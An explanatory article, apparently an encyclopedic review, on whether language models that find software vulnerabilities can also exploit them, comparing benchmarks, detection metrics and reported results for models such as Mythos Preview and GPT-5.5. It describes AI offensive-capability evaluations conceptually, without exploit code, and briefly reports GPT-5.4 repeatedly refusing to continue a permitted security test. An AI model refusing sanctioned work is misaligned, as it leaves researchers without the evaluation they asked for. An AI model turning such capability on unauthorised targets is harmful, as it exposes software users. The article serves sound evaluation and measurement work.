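# Do language models that find software vulnerabilities also write exploits for them?

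## The two skills and what it means for them to go together

A software vulnerability is a program flaw that an attacker could use. NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen official definitions in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, and the most widely shared one describes a weakness that "could be exploited or triggered by a threat source". An exploit is the input or program that an attacker uses to take advantage of the flaw. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) recounts how large language models progressed from labelling snippets of code as safe or unsafe to finding and exploiting flaws in production software. But finding a flaw and exploiting it are different tasks, and researchers mostly measure them with different tests.

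If finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits rest on one ability, a developer cannot withhold the offensive skill from a model without also losing the defensive skill that programmers want. The answer also bears on how long defenders have between the discovery of a bug and an attack. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic had restricted to selected partners that spring, cut the work of exploiting a newly disclosed flaw from weeks to hours. Attack records do not show such a change so far. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) looked at flaws that the US government listed as attacked within 90 days of publication, and found a median delay of 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026.

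### From a flawed line to an attacker's gain

Jamlabel, an invented program, prints labels for jam jars. It reads the jam's name from a file and copies it into a strip of memory with room for 32 characters. The programmer forgot to check that the name fits, and that missing check is the vulnerability. Jamlabel works correctly with short names like "plum", so it may run for years without a problem.

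A language model can encounter the flaw in two situations. In recognition, a tester shows the model the ten lines around the copy and asks whether they are vulnerable, and why. In discovery, the tester hands over all 400 files of Jamlabel and gives no hint where to look. "Detection" covers both. Lbath and colleagues reserve "discover" for cases where nobody has pointed the system to a candidate, but everyday usage is looser, and much of the argument over Mythos Preview was about the difference between the two tasks. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (April 2026), Fort, whose company AISLE runs its own bug-finding system, took a flaw that Mythos Preview had found by scanning hundreds of files of the FreeBSD operating system. Fort cut out the faulty function, added a note on its surroundings and showed it to eight small, cheap models, all of which identified the flaw. A commenter in the forum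 discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared discovery to finding a needle in a haystack, and recognition to telling a needle from a single straw.

Measuring recognition requires both sensitivity, the share of vulnerable code that a model flags as vulnerable, and specificity, the share of safe code that it passes as safe. A model that always answers "vulnerable" is useless even though its sensitivity is 100%, because its specificity is zero. Fort gave six models both the faulty FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. They flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18, a specificity of one third. Three of the six models never passed the repaired version as safe. The test covers only one function, so it can't estimate the models' specificity on code in general, but it does show that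 their perfect sensitivity score shouldn't be interpreted alone.

When someone enters a 500-character jam name into Jamlabel, the program crashes, and the jam maker loses a label and has to restart it. This is triggering, which means producing an input that makes a known vulnerability show itself, usually as a crash. Security researchers call the input a proof of concept. It shows that the bug is real and that an outsider's input can reach it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not show that an attacker could use the bug to do harm.

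Exploitation means using a vulnerability to get something an attacker wants. For example, a stranger might email the jam maker a label file that, when opened, makes Jamlabel run whatever instructions the stranger chose, with access to every document on the computer. This is called arbitrary code execution, and it is the strictest common standard for an exploit. Some tests also count lesser gains, such as reading a private file. For the self-executing contracts that hold cryptocurrency, the usual measure is money taken.

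To turn the crash into a gain, the stranger has to get past mitigations, which are built-in defences that make a vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it. For instance, many operating systems place a program's memory at different addresses on each run, so that an attacker can't predict where things are. The bug itself remains until someone adds the missing check on the length of the jam name.

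Published work does not always divide the process this way. Lbath and colleagues use a category, "validate", that covers any proof that a flaw is real, whether a crash or a working exploit. A high rating in this category does not show which of the two a system can produce.

A language model by itself only produces text. To open Jamlabel's files, run the program and try again after a failure, it needs a scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, instructions, memory and repeated attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple scaffold in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in a sealed container, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and let it read, run and debug until it filed a report or concluded that there was no bug. The model had first ranked the files from 1 to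 5 by how likely each was to hold an interesting bug, and parallel copies started on different files. Another copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and worth attention. The model and the scaffold both contribute to finding a bug this way, and how much the scaffold contributes depends on the model. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* found that the context added by the scaffold sharply raised the yield of weaker models but barely raised that of the strongest.

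### A shared basis, and what exploitation adds to it

To find the flaw in Jamlabel, a model has to work out what the copying line does when the name is too long, and exploiting the flaw starts from the same understanding. This is the simplest reason to expect the two skills to improve together, and Carlini and colleagues give a version of it for Mythos Preview. They write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for exploitation, and that the skill followed from "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", which also made the model better at repairing flaws. On this account, general ability, meaning what a model's scores on unrelated coding and reasoning tests have in common, improves both detection and exploitation. However, this is a developer's interpretation of its own model, and a strong model could be better at both tasks for two separate reasons.

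Each skill can also help the other. A working exploit proves that a suspected bug is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) otherwise keeps discovery and exploit development strictly separate, but it attributes Mythos Preview's low number of false alarms partly to the model's skill at writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues say they might have judged the FreeBSD flaw unexploitable from the source code alone, because a standard mitigation should have blocked any attack. Trying to write an exploit revealed that the mitigation did not cover that code.

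A model that can find a vulnerability may still be unable to exploit it, because turning a crash into an exploit requires different skills. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave models 898 real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers it, and asked them to achieve unauthorised code execution. They argue that reading source code is not enough for this, because the result depends on what is where in the running program's memory at a given moment. Exploitation also takes many steps, and one wrong step can undo the earlier ones. Successful runs by Mythos Preview averaged 55 minutes and about 225 calls to the model.

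Wang and colleagues first ran the test with the standard mitigations switched off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the bugs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120, and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, exploited 54. They then switched the mitigations on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45, GPT-5.5 on 21 and GPT-5.4 on 3. The four other models, which had solved between 4 and 15 tasks each, succeeded on none. Because the failed tasks weren't repeated, the counts could only go down, but the best model's drop of more than two thirds is far more than bad luck on a second try would explain. The flawed lines of code were the same in both rounds, so a test of whether the models could recognize the flaws would have given the same scores.

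There is a theoretical argument for the same view. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) defines an exploit by comparing a program as written, V, with the same program after translation into machine code, V↓. Let A be an attacker interacting with the machine code, C any surrounding code written in the original programming language, and B the behaviour that results. Then

Exploit(V) = { A : there is no C for which B(C[V]) corresponds to B(A[V↓]) }

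An attacker has an exploit when the running program behaves in a way that nothing written in the program's own language could cause. In Jamlabel's language, for example, a jam name cannot become instructions. A model that reasons only in that language can detect that a rule has been broken, but it cannot work out what the machine will do next.

The definition fits memory errors like the one in Jamlabel but leaves out many other flaws. Suppose an online version of Jamlabel let anyone log in with an empty password. The machine would be doing what the source code specifies, and anyone who understood the flaw would practically have the exploit already. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found several login bypasses of this general type. So the additional work needed to exploit a bug after finding it probably varies with the kind of bug, and a result from browser engines may not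 carry over to web applications.

### Three claims that people run together

"Models that find bugs can also exploit them" can mean at least three things. The first is co-occurrence, which means that models that score higher on detection also tend to score higher on exploitation. The second is that a single model does about equally well at both, so its level gap, the difference between its detection and exploitation scores, is small. Carlini and colleagues quote Anthropic's earlier verdict that Claude Opus 4.6, which preceded Mythos Preview, was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". That describes a level gap, and it is compatible with perfect co-occurrence. The third meaning is item-level dependence, which means that the bugs a model detects are the ones it can exploit.

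Two sets of results for four hypothetical models show how co-occurrence differs from the level gap. The scores are the percentages of bugs detected and exploited.

| Model | Same order: detection | Same order: exploitation | Same order: gap | Opposite order: detection | Opposite order: exploitation | Opposite order: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90 | 20 | 70 | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Birch | 80 | 15 | 65 | 52 | 51 | 1 |
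| Cedar | 70 | 10 | 60 | 51 | 52 | −1 |
| Elm | 60 | 5 | 55 | 50 | 53 | −3 |

In the same-order results, detection and exploitation rank the models identically, so the rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, is 1. Yet even Ash, the best exploiter, fails to exploit most of what it can detect. In the opposite-order results the rank correlation is −1, although no model's two scores differ by more than three points. Rank correlation compares the order of the models, not how close their two scores are. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes a similar problem with medical scans, where the correlation between two raters can be close to 1 although they seldom agree. The rankings also need caution because four models have only 24 possible orders, so two unrelated tests would rank them identically by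 chance one time in 24. Differences of one point, as in the opposite-order results, probably wouldn't recur if the test were run again.

A dissociation occurs when one skill changes, or differs between models, while the other does not. For example, Ash and Birch would show a dissociation if they had the same detection score but Ash exploited four times as many bugs as Birch.

### Tests too hard or too easy to rank anyone

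Models can be ranked only if their scores differ. A test has a floor effect when it is so hard that most models score zero, and a ceiling effect when it is so easy that most get full marks. Both occur in this field. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome, and graded exploitation in 16 steps. The eight publicly available models routinely triggered crashes. With the same plain scaffold for every model, none of the eight reached arbitrary code execution on any flaw, while Mythos Preview did so on 18. A correlation between detection and code execution across these nine models would depend entirely on Mythos Preview, because the other eight tie at zero. Fort's recognition test had a ceiling effect, since all eight models found the FreeBSD flaw.

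The highest achievable score on a test can be well below 100%. Epoch AI points out that faulty problem statements may put the last few per cent out of reach, and that Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was hidden on tests where scores were close to the maximum. Exploitation tests have a further limit, because some bugs cannot be exploited by anyone. ExploitGym estimates that 60 to 70% of its 898 vulnerabilities permit code execution with mitigations off, so Epoch AI scores models against 65% of them, or about 584. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all the bugs and 27% of those estimated to be exploitable. A bug that nobody could exploit raises a model's detection score if the model finds it but can only lower its exploitation score, so part of any level gap measured on a test with such bugs is due to the bugs rather than the model's ability.

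### Bug by bug

Determining whether a model is more or less likely to exploit the bugs it detects requires results for each bug, not just totals. Suppose a model detects 60 out of 100 bugs and, in a separate test on the same bugs, exploits 20. All 20 could be among the 60 it detected, or none could be. If the two skills were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 12, because 60% of 20 is 12.

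There are many examples of bugs that a model found but could not exploit. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many remotely triggerable memory errors in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, but had not managed to exploit any of them after several thousand scans. It also failed to produce a working exploit for a flaw it found in software that keeps a cloud provider's customers isolated from one another. These cases show that detecting a bug is not enough to exploit it. Exploitation could still depend on detection, because dependence only requires that exploitation succeed more often on bugs the model detects than on bugs it misses.

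To check that, a researcher also needs to include the bugs the model missed. If the test requires a model to find a bug before exploiting it, every exploited bug will also be a detected one, whatever the model's abilities. Wang and colleagues avoid this by giving the models the vulnerability, but the models did not always use it. GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on 210 tasks, but on 90 of them it exploited a different flaw. Counting those 90 as exploits of the bugs it was given would add false successes to the bug-by-bug record.

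## Choosing a test of detection

Researchers need a detection score that ranks models correctly to find out whether detection and exploitation improve together. Four tests are common. A model can label a single function as vulnerable or safe, judge both a vulnerable function and its repaired version, audit all the files of a project, or search current software for new bugs, which are counted once experts confirm them. The first two tests measure recognition, while the last two come closer to measuring discovery. Each test is incomplete, and a model that does well on one may do badly on another.

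### Labelling a single function

A labelling test is easy to run and mark, but the model doesn't have to search for the vulnerability, and the test often leaves out information needed to choose the right label. For example, if another part of Jamlabel cut every jam name to 32 characters before the copying function ran, the missing check would be harmless, but nobody could know that from the copying function alone.

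In Fort's tests on Anthropic's showcase bugs, each model received the code in a single request, with no tools. In the FreeBSD test, which all eight models passed, Fort also told them in the prompt that the sender controlled the length of the data. The cheapest of the eight, GPT-OSS-20b, costs about 10 cents per million tokens (chunks of text).

The same eight models got very different results on the other showcase bug, a 27-year-old flaw in the network code of OpenBSD, another operating system. Finding it requires working out what happens when a very large counter wraps around to a small number. Fort gave GPT-OSS-120b an A+ for reconstructing the full chain of reasoning that Anthropic had published, and Kimi K2 an A−. The other six grades ranged from B+ to an F for Qwen3 32B, whose answer called the code robust. The prompts sometimes included hints, such as an instruction to consider wraparound,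 so the models would probably have done worse unaided.

Fort also gave more than 25 models a piece of safe code that looks dangerous, a short Java program from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security exercises. The program seems to put a user's text into a database command, but it discards the text first. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged it safe in all three of their runs, DeepSeek R1 did so in all four of its runs, and GPT-OSS-20b was right too. Eight of the 13 Anthropic models and most of the OpenAI models reported a vulnerability that wasn't there. Fort describes this as close to inverse scaling, with small models beating large ones. But the result comes from one program, which the models had almost certainly seen in training. The test dates from May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 has since passed it.

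After the FreeBSD test, Fort told the models which mitigations applied to the flaw and asked whether an attacker could exploit it. Seven models scored between B and A. A follow-up question described a practical limit that Mythos Preview's exploit had to work around. None of the models proposed Mythos Preview's solution, although several proposed others that looked plausible. Fort didn't run any of the proposed solutions, so the grades measure how well a model writes about exploitation. A researcher who used them as exploitation scores would be correlating one written test with another.

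### Adding the repaired version

Fort's rerun with the repaired FreeBSD function makes it possible to calculate how well the six models in it really told the two versions apart. Their sensitivity was 1 and their specificity 0.33. Statisticians combine the two in a score called Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 1 + 0.33 − 1 = 0.33

J is 1 for a model that is always right and 0 for a model whose answers don't depend on whether the code is vulnerable. For example, a model that flags everything scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and so does a model that flags a random 70% of functions (0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0). The table lists J for each of the six models next to the OpenBSD grades.

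| Model | Faulty version flagged | Repaired version passed | J | OpenBSD grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | C |

Qwen3 32B came second on one bug and last on the other, which suggests that a detection score must be based on many bugs to be a useful measure of a model's ability.

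A test that includes safe code can still mislead if it uses a poor score. Many papers report F1, which averages sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged code that is vulnerable. F1 can look respectable even when a model does not distinguish vulnerable code from safe code. On a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, a model that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

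Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, showed that this happens with real models. They collected functions from before and after a security fix and asked seven commercial and large open models about each version separately. On their main set of 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1, 0.672, which is hardly more than a model that flags everything would get. It flagged both versions in 82% of pairs. Grok 4.3 had almost the same F1, 0.667, but its J was 0.22, compared with 0.09 for GPT-5.2.

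Pairs also make it easy to see where J comes from. Let C be the share of pairs in which the model is right about both versions, F the share in which it flags both, P the share in which it passes both, and R the share in which it gets them the wrong way round. The four shares add up to 1, so

sensitivity = C + F

specificity = C + P

J = (C + F) + (C + P) − 1 = C − R

Many papers report only C, which guessing can inflate. Tossing a coin for each function gives a C of 0.25, which is higher than the scores of 65 of the 68 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested. But coin tosses also reverse 25% of pairs, so their J is 0.

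For 37 of the 68 models, J was too close to zero to rule out guessing, and even the best model reached only about 0.22. C was between 0.06 and 0.25 for every combination of the seven main models and six sets of pairs, which is close to a floor effect. Cichoń and Dmitruk could distinguish models ranked next to each other in only 3 of 36 comparisons. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, did about as well as models that are far stronger at most other tasks. Any correlation between these scores and exploitation would therefore mostly reflect noise.

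The reason for the low scores is less clear. Nearly all the models gave both versions the same answer more often than chance would predict, so their verdicts seem to depend on the code that the two versions share and not on the repair. Some pairs may be impossible to judge without the surrounding program, and nobody has measured how well human experts do on them. But the models' internal activity does contain some relevant information. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on it, which ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one in 78% of pairs of similar length. The classifier mainly responded to the code that repairs add, however, and on pairs where the repair removed code it was right only 55% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time.

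J treats a missed bug and a false alarm as equally bad, but a user may not. MatterSec Labs' *SecLens* tests 12 models on 203 vulnerable pieces of code and 203 repaired ones, then weights the results for different jobs. Qwen3-Coder gets an A under the weighting for a head of engineering and a D under the one for a chief information security officer. When studying co-occurrence, it is safer to publish sensitivity and specificity separately, so that readers can check whether the ranking holds under a different weighting.

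### What happens when the model has to search

The haystack objection to Fort's tests is that isolating the faulty function removes the search for the bug. Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, tested this objection directly on the same two bugs in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models either the whole file or only the faulty function, and ran each version eight times.

When given only the FreeBSD function, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the flaw in all 24 of their runs. When given the whole file, the five models named the right function as their main finding in 2 of 40 runs. Opus 4.6 reported it in seven of its eight runs, but only after reporting a different bug. On the OpenBSD bug, only 1 of 40 whole-file runs had the right function as the main finding. A single file is still far less code to search than an operating system.

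Fort had already conceded that scores on isolated code are an upper bound for an autonomous scan, but argued that a good scaffold would isolate the code. Fort's follow-up article, *System Over Model*, gave evidence for this. It described a simple scanner that sends every file in a project to a cheap model, which writes a short security briefing on the file, looks for bugs, and then reviews its own reports several times. Six models each scanned the faulty 1,653-line FreeBSD file three times and the repaired file three times. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the faulty file and did not report it in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file. This gives a sensitivity of 0.72, a specificity of 0.94 and a J of 0.67, twice the value for isolated code. The comparison is generous to the scanner, however, because only three of the models were in both tests, and a false report about something else in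 the repaired file did not count as an error.

Fort then ran the scanner with GPT-5.4 nano on the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of reports passed the automatic review, and people using coding assistants checked the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. Several were real bugs, and the maintainer of the affected code confirmed one. So a cheap model can search a large codebase if it reads everything, but then someone has to sort through the false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of safe files would raise about 350 false alarms on a project of this size. The article doesn't report a scan that recovered the harder OpenBSD bug, and it says the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 flaws AISLE had found in the encryption library OpenSSL. The reply therefore shows that search is affordable for some bugs, but not that a model's score for recognizing bugs can stand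 in for its score for discovering them.

One way to measure search by itself is to use only bugs that models can recognize. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've done some things*, describes a small benchmark of nine bugs that Mythos Preview had found. The author first checked that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify each bug when pointed directly at it, then tested models without telling them where to look. If a model can recognize all nine bugs but finds only three, it missed the other six because its search failed.

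### Auditing a whole repository

Repository tests use bugs that are already public, so the tester knows what the model should find. The tester can therefore calculate sensitivity, but not specificity, because nobody knows which other parts of a large project are safe. *SWE-Test* (2026) points out that an agent gets no credit on these tests for finding a different real bug.

Models still have plenty of room to improve on several of these benchmarks. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, August 2026), built from 184 published security advisories, requires models to name the place where an attacker's input enters the program, the place where it does damage, and the path between them. Of the 31 hardest cases, the best combination of model and scaffold, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found 7 (23%). The same model in a different scaffold found only 3. Ji and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial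 models, which might do better. More importantly, the models see the advisory's title and description, so they are locating a known bug rather than discovering an unknown one.

AISLE's own benchmark, *HoF-Bench*, gives models the location of each bug, as a list of one to seven files to examine, but not its description. It uses 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's system had found in eight projects. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) deliberately left out the strongest models and tested ten cheaper ones. GPT-5.6 luna did best, finding 65 bugs (68%) over four attempts. Only 2 of the 50 bugs in JavaScript and PHP escaped all ten models when the models also had an automatically written briefing, compared with 9 of the 45 bugs in C. A model's rank on such a test could therefore change with the mix of languages, and many exploitation tests consist mainly of memory errors in C and C++.

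*SWE-Test* doesn't need a list of bugs. It has models predict inputs to programs, on the theory that this and finding vulnerabilities both require understanding code, exploring different paths through it and learning from feedback. The best of 15 combinations of model and scaffold had a pass rate of 55%. The score can distinguish between models, but a model could be good at predicting inputs and still be unable to identify where to look for a flaw.

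These tests avoid a ceiling effect, but each gives the model a description or a location, or replaces the search for bugs with another task. A researcher who wants to study discovery could run *HoF-Bench*'s eight projects without naming the files, and check how many of the model's other reports are real. That would come closer to testing the skill that exploitation tests usually assume.

### Source code and running websites

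Testing the same models in two ways can show whether their ranking is stable. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) set out to test six general models and two specialised security models both on labelling functions and on "black-box" testing, in which a model attacks a running website without seeing its source code. The researchers had an interest in the outcome because the specialised models, SuperIntel Defense-LLM and SuperIntel Attack-LLM, are their own.

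The labelling test had 78 vulnerable and 72 safe functions, and models had to identify the type of flaw as well as detect it. The results cover seven of the eight models and exclude the attack model. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of safe functions that a model flagged, and J is sensitivity minus that rate.

| Model | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 85% | 10% | 0.75 |
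| Codex 5.3 | 82% | 15% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 28% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 36% | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 43% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 46% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 33% | 0.41 |

Ranking models by sensitivity, which counts only the bugs they find, gives nearly the opposite order at the top from ranking them by J. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drops from first by sensitivity to fifth by J, while Codex 5.3 rises from sixth to second.

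For the black-box test, Dahiya and colleagues built five web applications with 118 known vulnerabilities. They don't give a full ranking of the models, so it is impossible to calculate a correlation between the two modes. GPT-5.4 did not complete the most structured test because it kept refusing to continue. The only direct comparison between general models is between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using a scaffold that prescribes a testing procedure for each type of flaw. Claude Code found 83 of the 118 vulnerabilities and Gemini found 48, although Gemini found more on two of the five applications. On the labelling test, Gemini had been ahead of both Claude models.

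This reversal is weak evidence that the ranking doesn't hold across modes. It involves only two systems, and the scaffold had a larger effect than the model. Claude Code found only 17 vulnerabilities when it had neither the procedure nor extra security tools. The paper's summary figures are also unreliable. It states that general models found 4 to 8% of the vulnerabilities without extra tools, but 17 out of 118 is 14%. Still, the two modes require different skills, which could explain the reversal. Gemini lost track of the task in long sessions, which can't happen when a model labels one function. Dahiya and colleagues also define a true finding as one with confirmed exploitability, so their black-box score already includes some exploitation. Pairing it with an exploitation test would make detection and exploitation look more closely related than they are.

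### Counting confirmed new bugs

Finding new bugs in current software is the most direct evidence that a model can discover them. Nobody chose the files for the model or described the bugs to it, and the answers can't have been in its training data. But the total number of bugs in the software is unknown, so a count of new bugs can't be used to calculate sensitivity, the fraction of existing bugs that the model finds.

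The count also depends on how many people can check the reports. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reported that Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects by May 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726, or 91%, to be real. Only 97 fixes had reached the projects. A researcher could therefore credit the model with finding 97 bugs, 1,726 or about 20,000. The largest figure assumes that the unchecked reports are real as often as the checked ones.

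Results vary with the project, too. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that about 30% of the findings at the security company Palo Alto Networks were false, and that Mythos Preview found a single low-severity bug in the file-transfer tool curl. Bug counts are a fair way to compare two models only if both scanned the same version of the same software, with equal budgets and equally strict reviewers. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might also have found the many bugs credited to Mythos Preview if anyone had run those models on the same code.

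### Equal totals can hide different finds

Even a fair comparison of totals doesn't show whether two models found the same bugs. In November 2026, the software security company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the openly available GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects. Echo started with 446 reports and removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that no attacker could reach, which left 121 potential issues (Mitchell, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, 2026). According to Echo's announcement (*Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities*, IT Business Net, 2026), 100 of these issues were found by only one model each, 20 by two models and 1 by all three, so two models could each have found 50 issues with none in common.

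*Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) describes a flaw that only Mythos 5.1 found. GLM-5.3 never opened the part of the code that contained it. GPT-5.6 Sol read that part but did not recognize the flaw, as it was looking for a different kind of attack. A table of totals would not show the difference between these two misses.

Echo sells a product that runs several models on the same code, so low overlap is good for its business. Some of the 121 issues may not be real vulnerabilities, and false findings reported by only one model would raise the number of issues that only one model found. Smith reports that Echo tried to exploit the 55 issues that the models had rated high or critical, and that its attempts failed completely for 13 of them. GLM-5.3 wrote the test exploits for all three models' findings.

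Each model also ran only once per project, so some of the disagreement must be due to chance. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek and colleagues found that one pass by a model recovered on average 68% of the bugs that the same model found over four passes. In Echo's study, the average model found about 48 of the 121 issues, or 39% of what the three models found together. If repeated runs in Echo's setting varied only as much as in *HoF-Bench*, the models do tend to miss different issues. But Echo's models had whole projects to explore, which leaves more room for chance than a fixed set of files.

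Other evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. The security consultancy SRLabs found that four models caught different categories of flaw in two codebases. In *HoF-Bench*, however, one pass from each of the four leading models found an expected 68 bugs, only three more than four passes of the best model. To compare detection with exploitation bug by bug, a researcher should therefore run each model several times and record the bugs found in each run. A single run would miss many bugs that the model can detect, and any exploit it wrote for them would look like exploitation without detection.

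## Choosing a test of exploitation

Researchers comparing detection scores with exploitation scores must decide what counts as an exploit, since the word can mean anything from crashing a program to taking it over. How much they require an attack to achieve largely determines whether detection and exploitation appear to go together. Published counts also use the term differently. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated pipeline that had validated 948 flaws in Linux and generated patches for them. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* reported these as 948 exploits.

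### What each stage gives an attacker

An attacker may be able to do more than crash Jamlabel without being able to run their own code on the jam maker's computer. They might first be able to read or change a few labels, and later everything Jamlabel holds in memory, such as the printer's password. A tester could reasonably require either of these abilities, or running code, before counting an attack as an exploit, and some testers require only a crash.

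Lee and Brumley grade these stages separately in ExploitBench, which has 16 graded steps in five tiers. Their target, V8, confines the code from a web page to a sealed-off part of memory, so an attacker has to escape it to reach the rest of the program.

| Tier | Steps | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the flaw | 2 | Nothing yet, but the faulty lines run |
| Triggering | 3 | A crash or another visible malfunction |
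| Engine level | 4 | Reading or changing data inside the compartment |
| Whole program | 5 | Learning the program's memory layout, and reading or changing data outside the compartment |
| Control | 2 | Deciding what the program does next, and running their own code |

### Triggering a known bug

AI companies often report scores on *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a triggering test built from 1,507 past bugs in 188 open-source projects. For each bug, the model receives a short description and the code from before the repair, typically more than 1,000 files. It then has to produce an input that triggers the bug. The grader runs this input on the program from before and after the repair, and counts a success only if the input crashes the unrepaired version but not the repaired one.

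The test was hard at first. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 17.9% of the bugs, and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, on 22.0% of a sample of 300. By June 2026, LLM Stats, which collects developer-reported scores, listed GLM-5.1 at 68.7%, GPT-5.5 at 81.8% and Claude Mythos Preview at 83.1%. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that the security industry should move on from this version of the test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *POMA* that recent combinations of model and scaffold exceed 90%. They also note that GLM-5.1 scored 84.0% in a different scaffold, above the score listed for Mythos Preview.

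CyberGym therefore can't rank the leading models reliably. With 1,507 bugs, the standard error of a score near 83% is

√(0.83 × 0.17 / 1,507) ≈ 0.01

or about one percentage point. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is 1.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Yet on ExploitBench, in the same plain scaffold, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 bugs and GPT-5.5 on none. A study that used CyberGym as its exploitation test would conclude that the two models were equally good at exploitation.

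The version of a model matters as well. Epoch AI notes that testers used two versions of Mythos Preview, and that the early one was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. A researcher who takes a detection score from one version and an exploitation score from the other could mistake a difference between the versions for a difference between the skills.

### Why triggering is neither detection nor exploitation

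CyberGym's descriptions give the type of bug, its cause and roughly where it is, so the model doesn't have to discover the bug. GPT-4.1 triggered about 9% of the bugs when given a description and only 3.5% without one.

Triggering a bug doesn't require recognizing it either. The bugs in CyberGym come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that triggered them by feeding programs random inputs until something crashed, without understanding any code. A language model can't try nearly as many inputs, so it benefits from understanding the bug, but it also needs to know how to construct a valid file. In CyberGym, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on only about 10% of the bugs whose known triggering input was longer than 100 bytes. A model may understand such a bug perfectly and still fail because, for example, it produces a malformed image file that the program rejects.

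A crash isn't an exploit either, so a triggering score is best treated as a third measurement, between finding and exploitation. It may still be related to both. Wang and colleagues ran two models on the current versions of 431 projects without describing any vulnerability to them. GPT-5, which had the higher CyberGym score when it reasoned at length, found 22 new vulnerabilities, and GPT-4.1 found 7. But two models are too few to generalize from, and a model got credit for a discovery only if it caused a crash.

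*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) removed the descriptions from 920 bugs of the same kind and asked models to find, trigger and repair a bug within 90 minutes and a $10 budget. GPT-5.4 triggered some bug in 68% of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 40%, but many of these were not the intended bugs. The models triggered a bug and produced a repair that also fixed the intended one in only 22%, 21% and 16% of tasks, respectively. GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini shrinks from 20 points to less than 2 when only the intended bug counts. Comparing these results with exploitation bug by bug requires this stricter count.

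The $10 spending limit also lowered the result for Opus 4.6, which costs more per token than the other two models. Without the limit, it triggered a bug in 66% of tasks instead of 40%.

### How the grading rule changes the ranking

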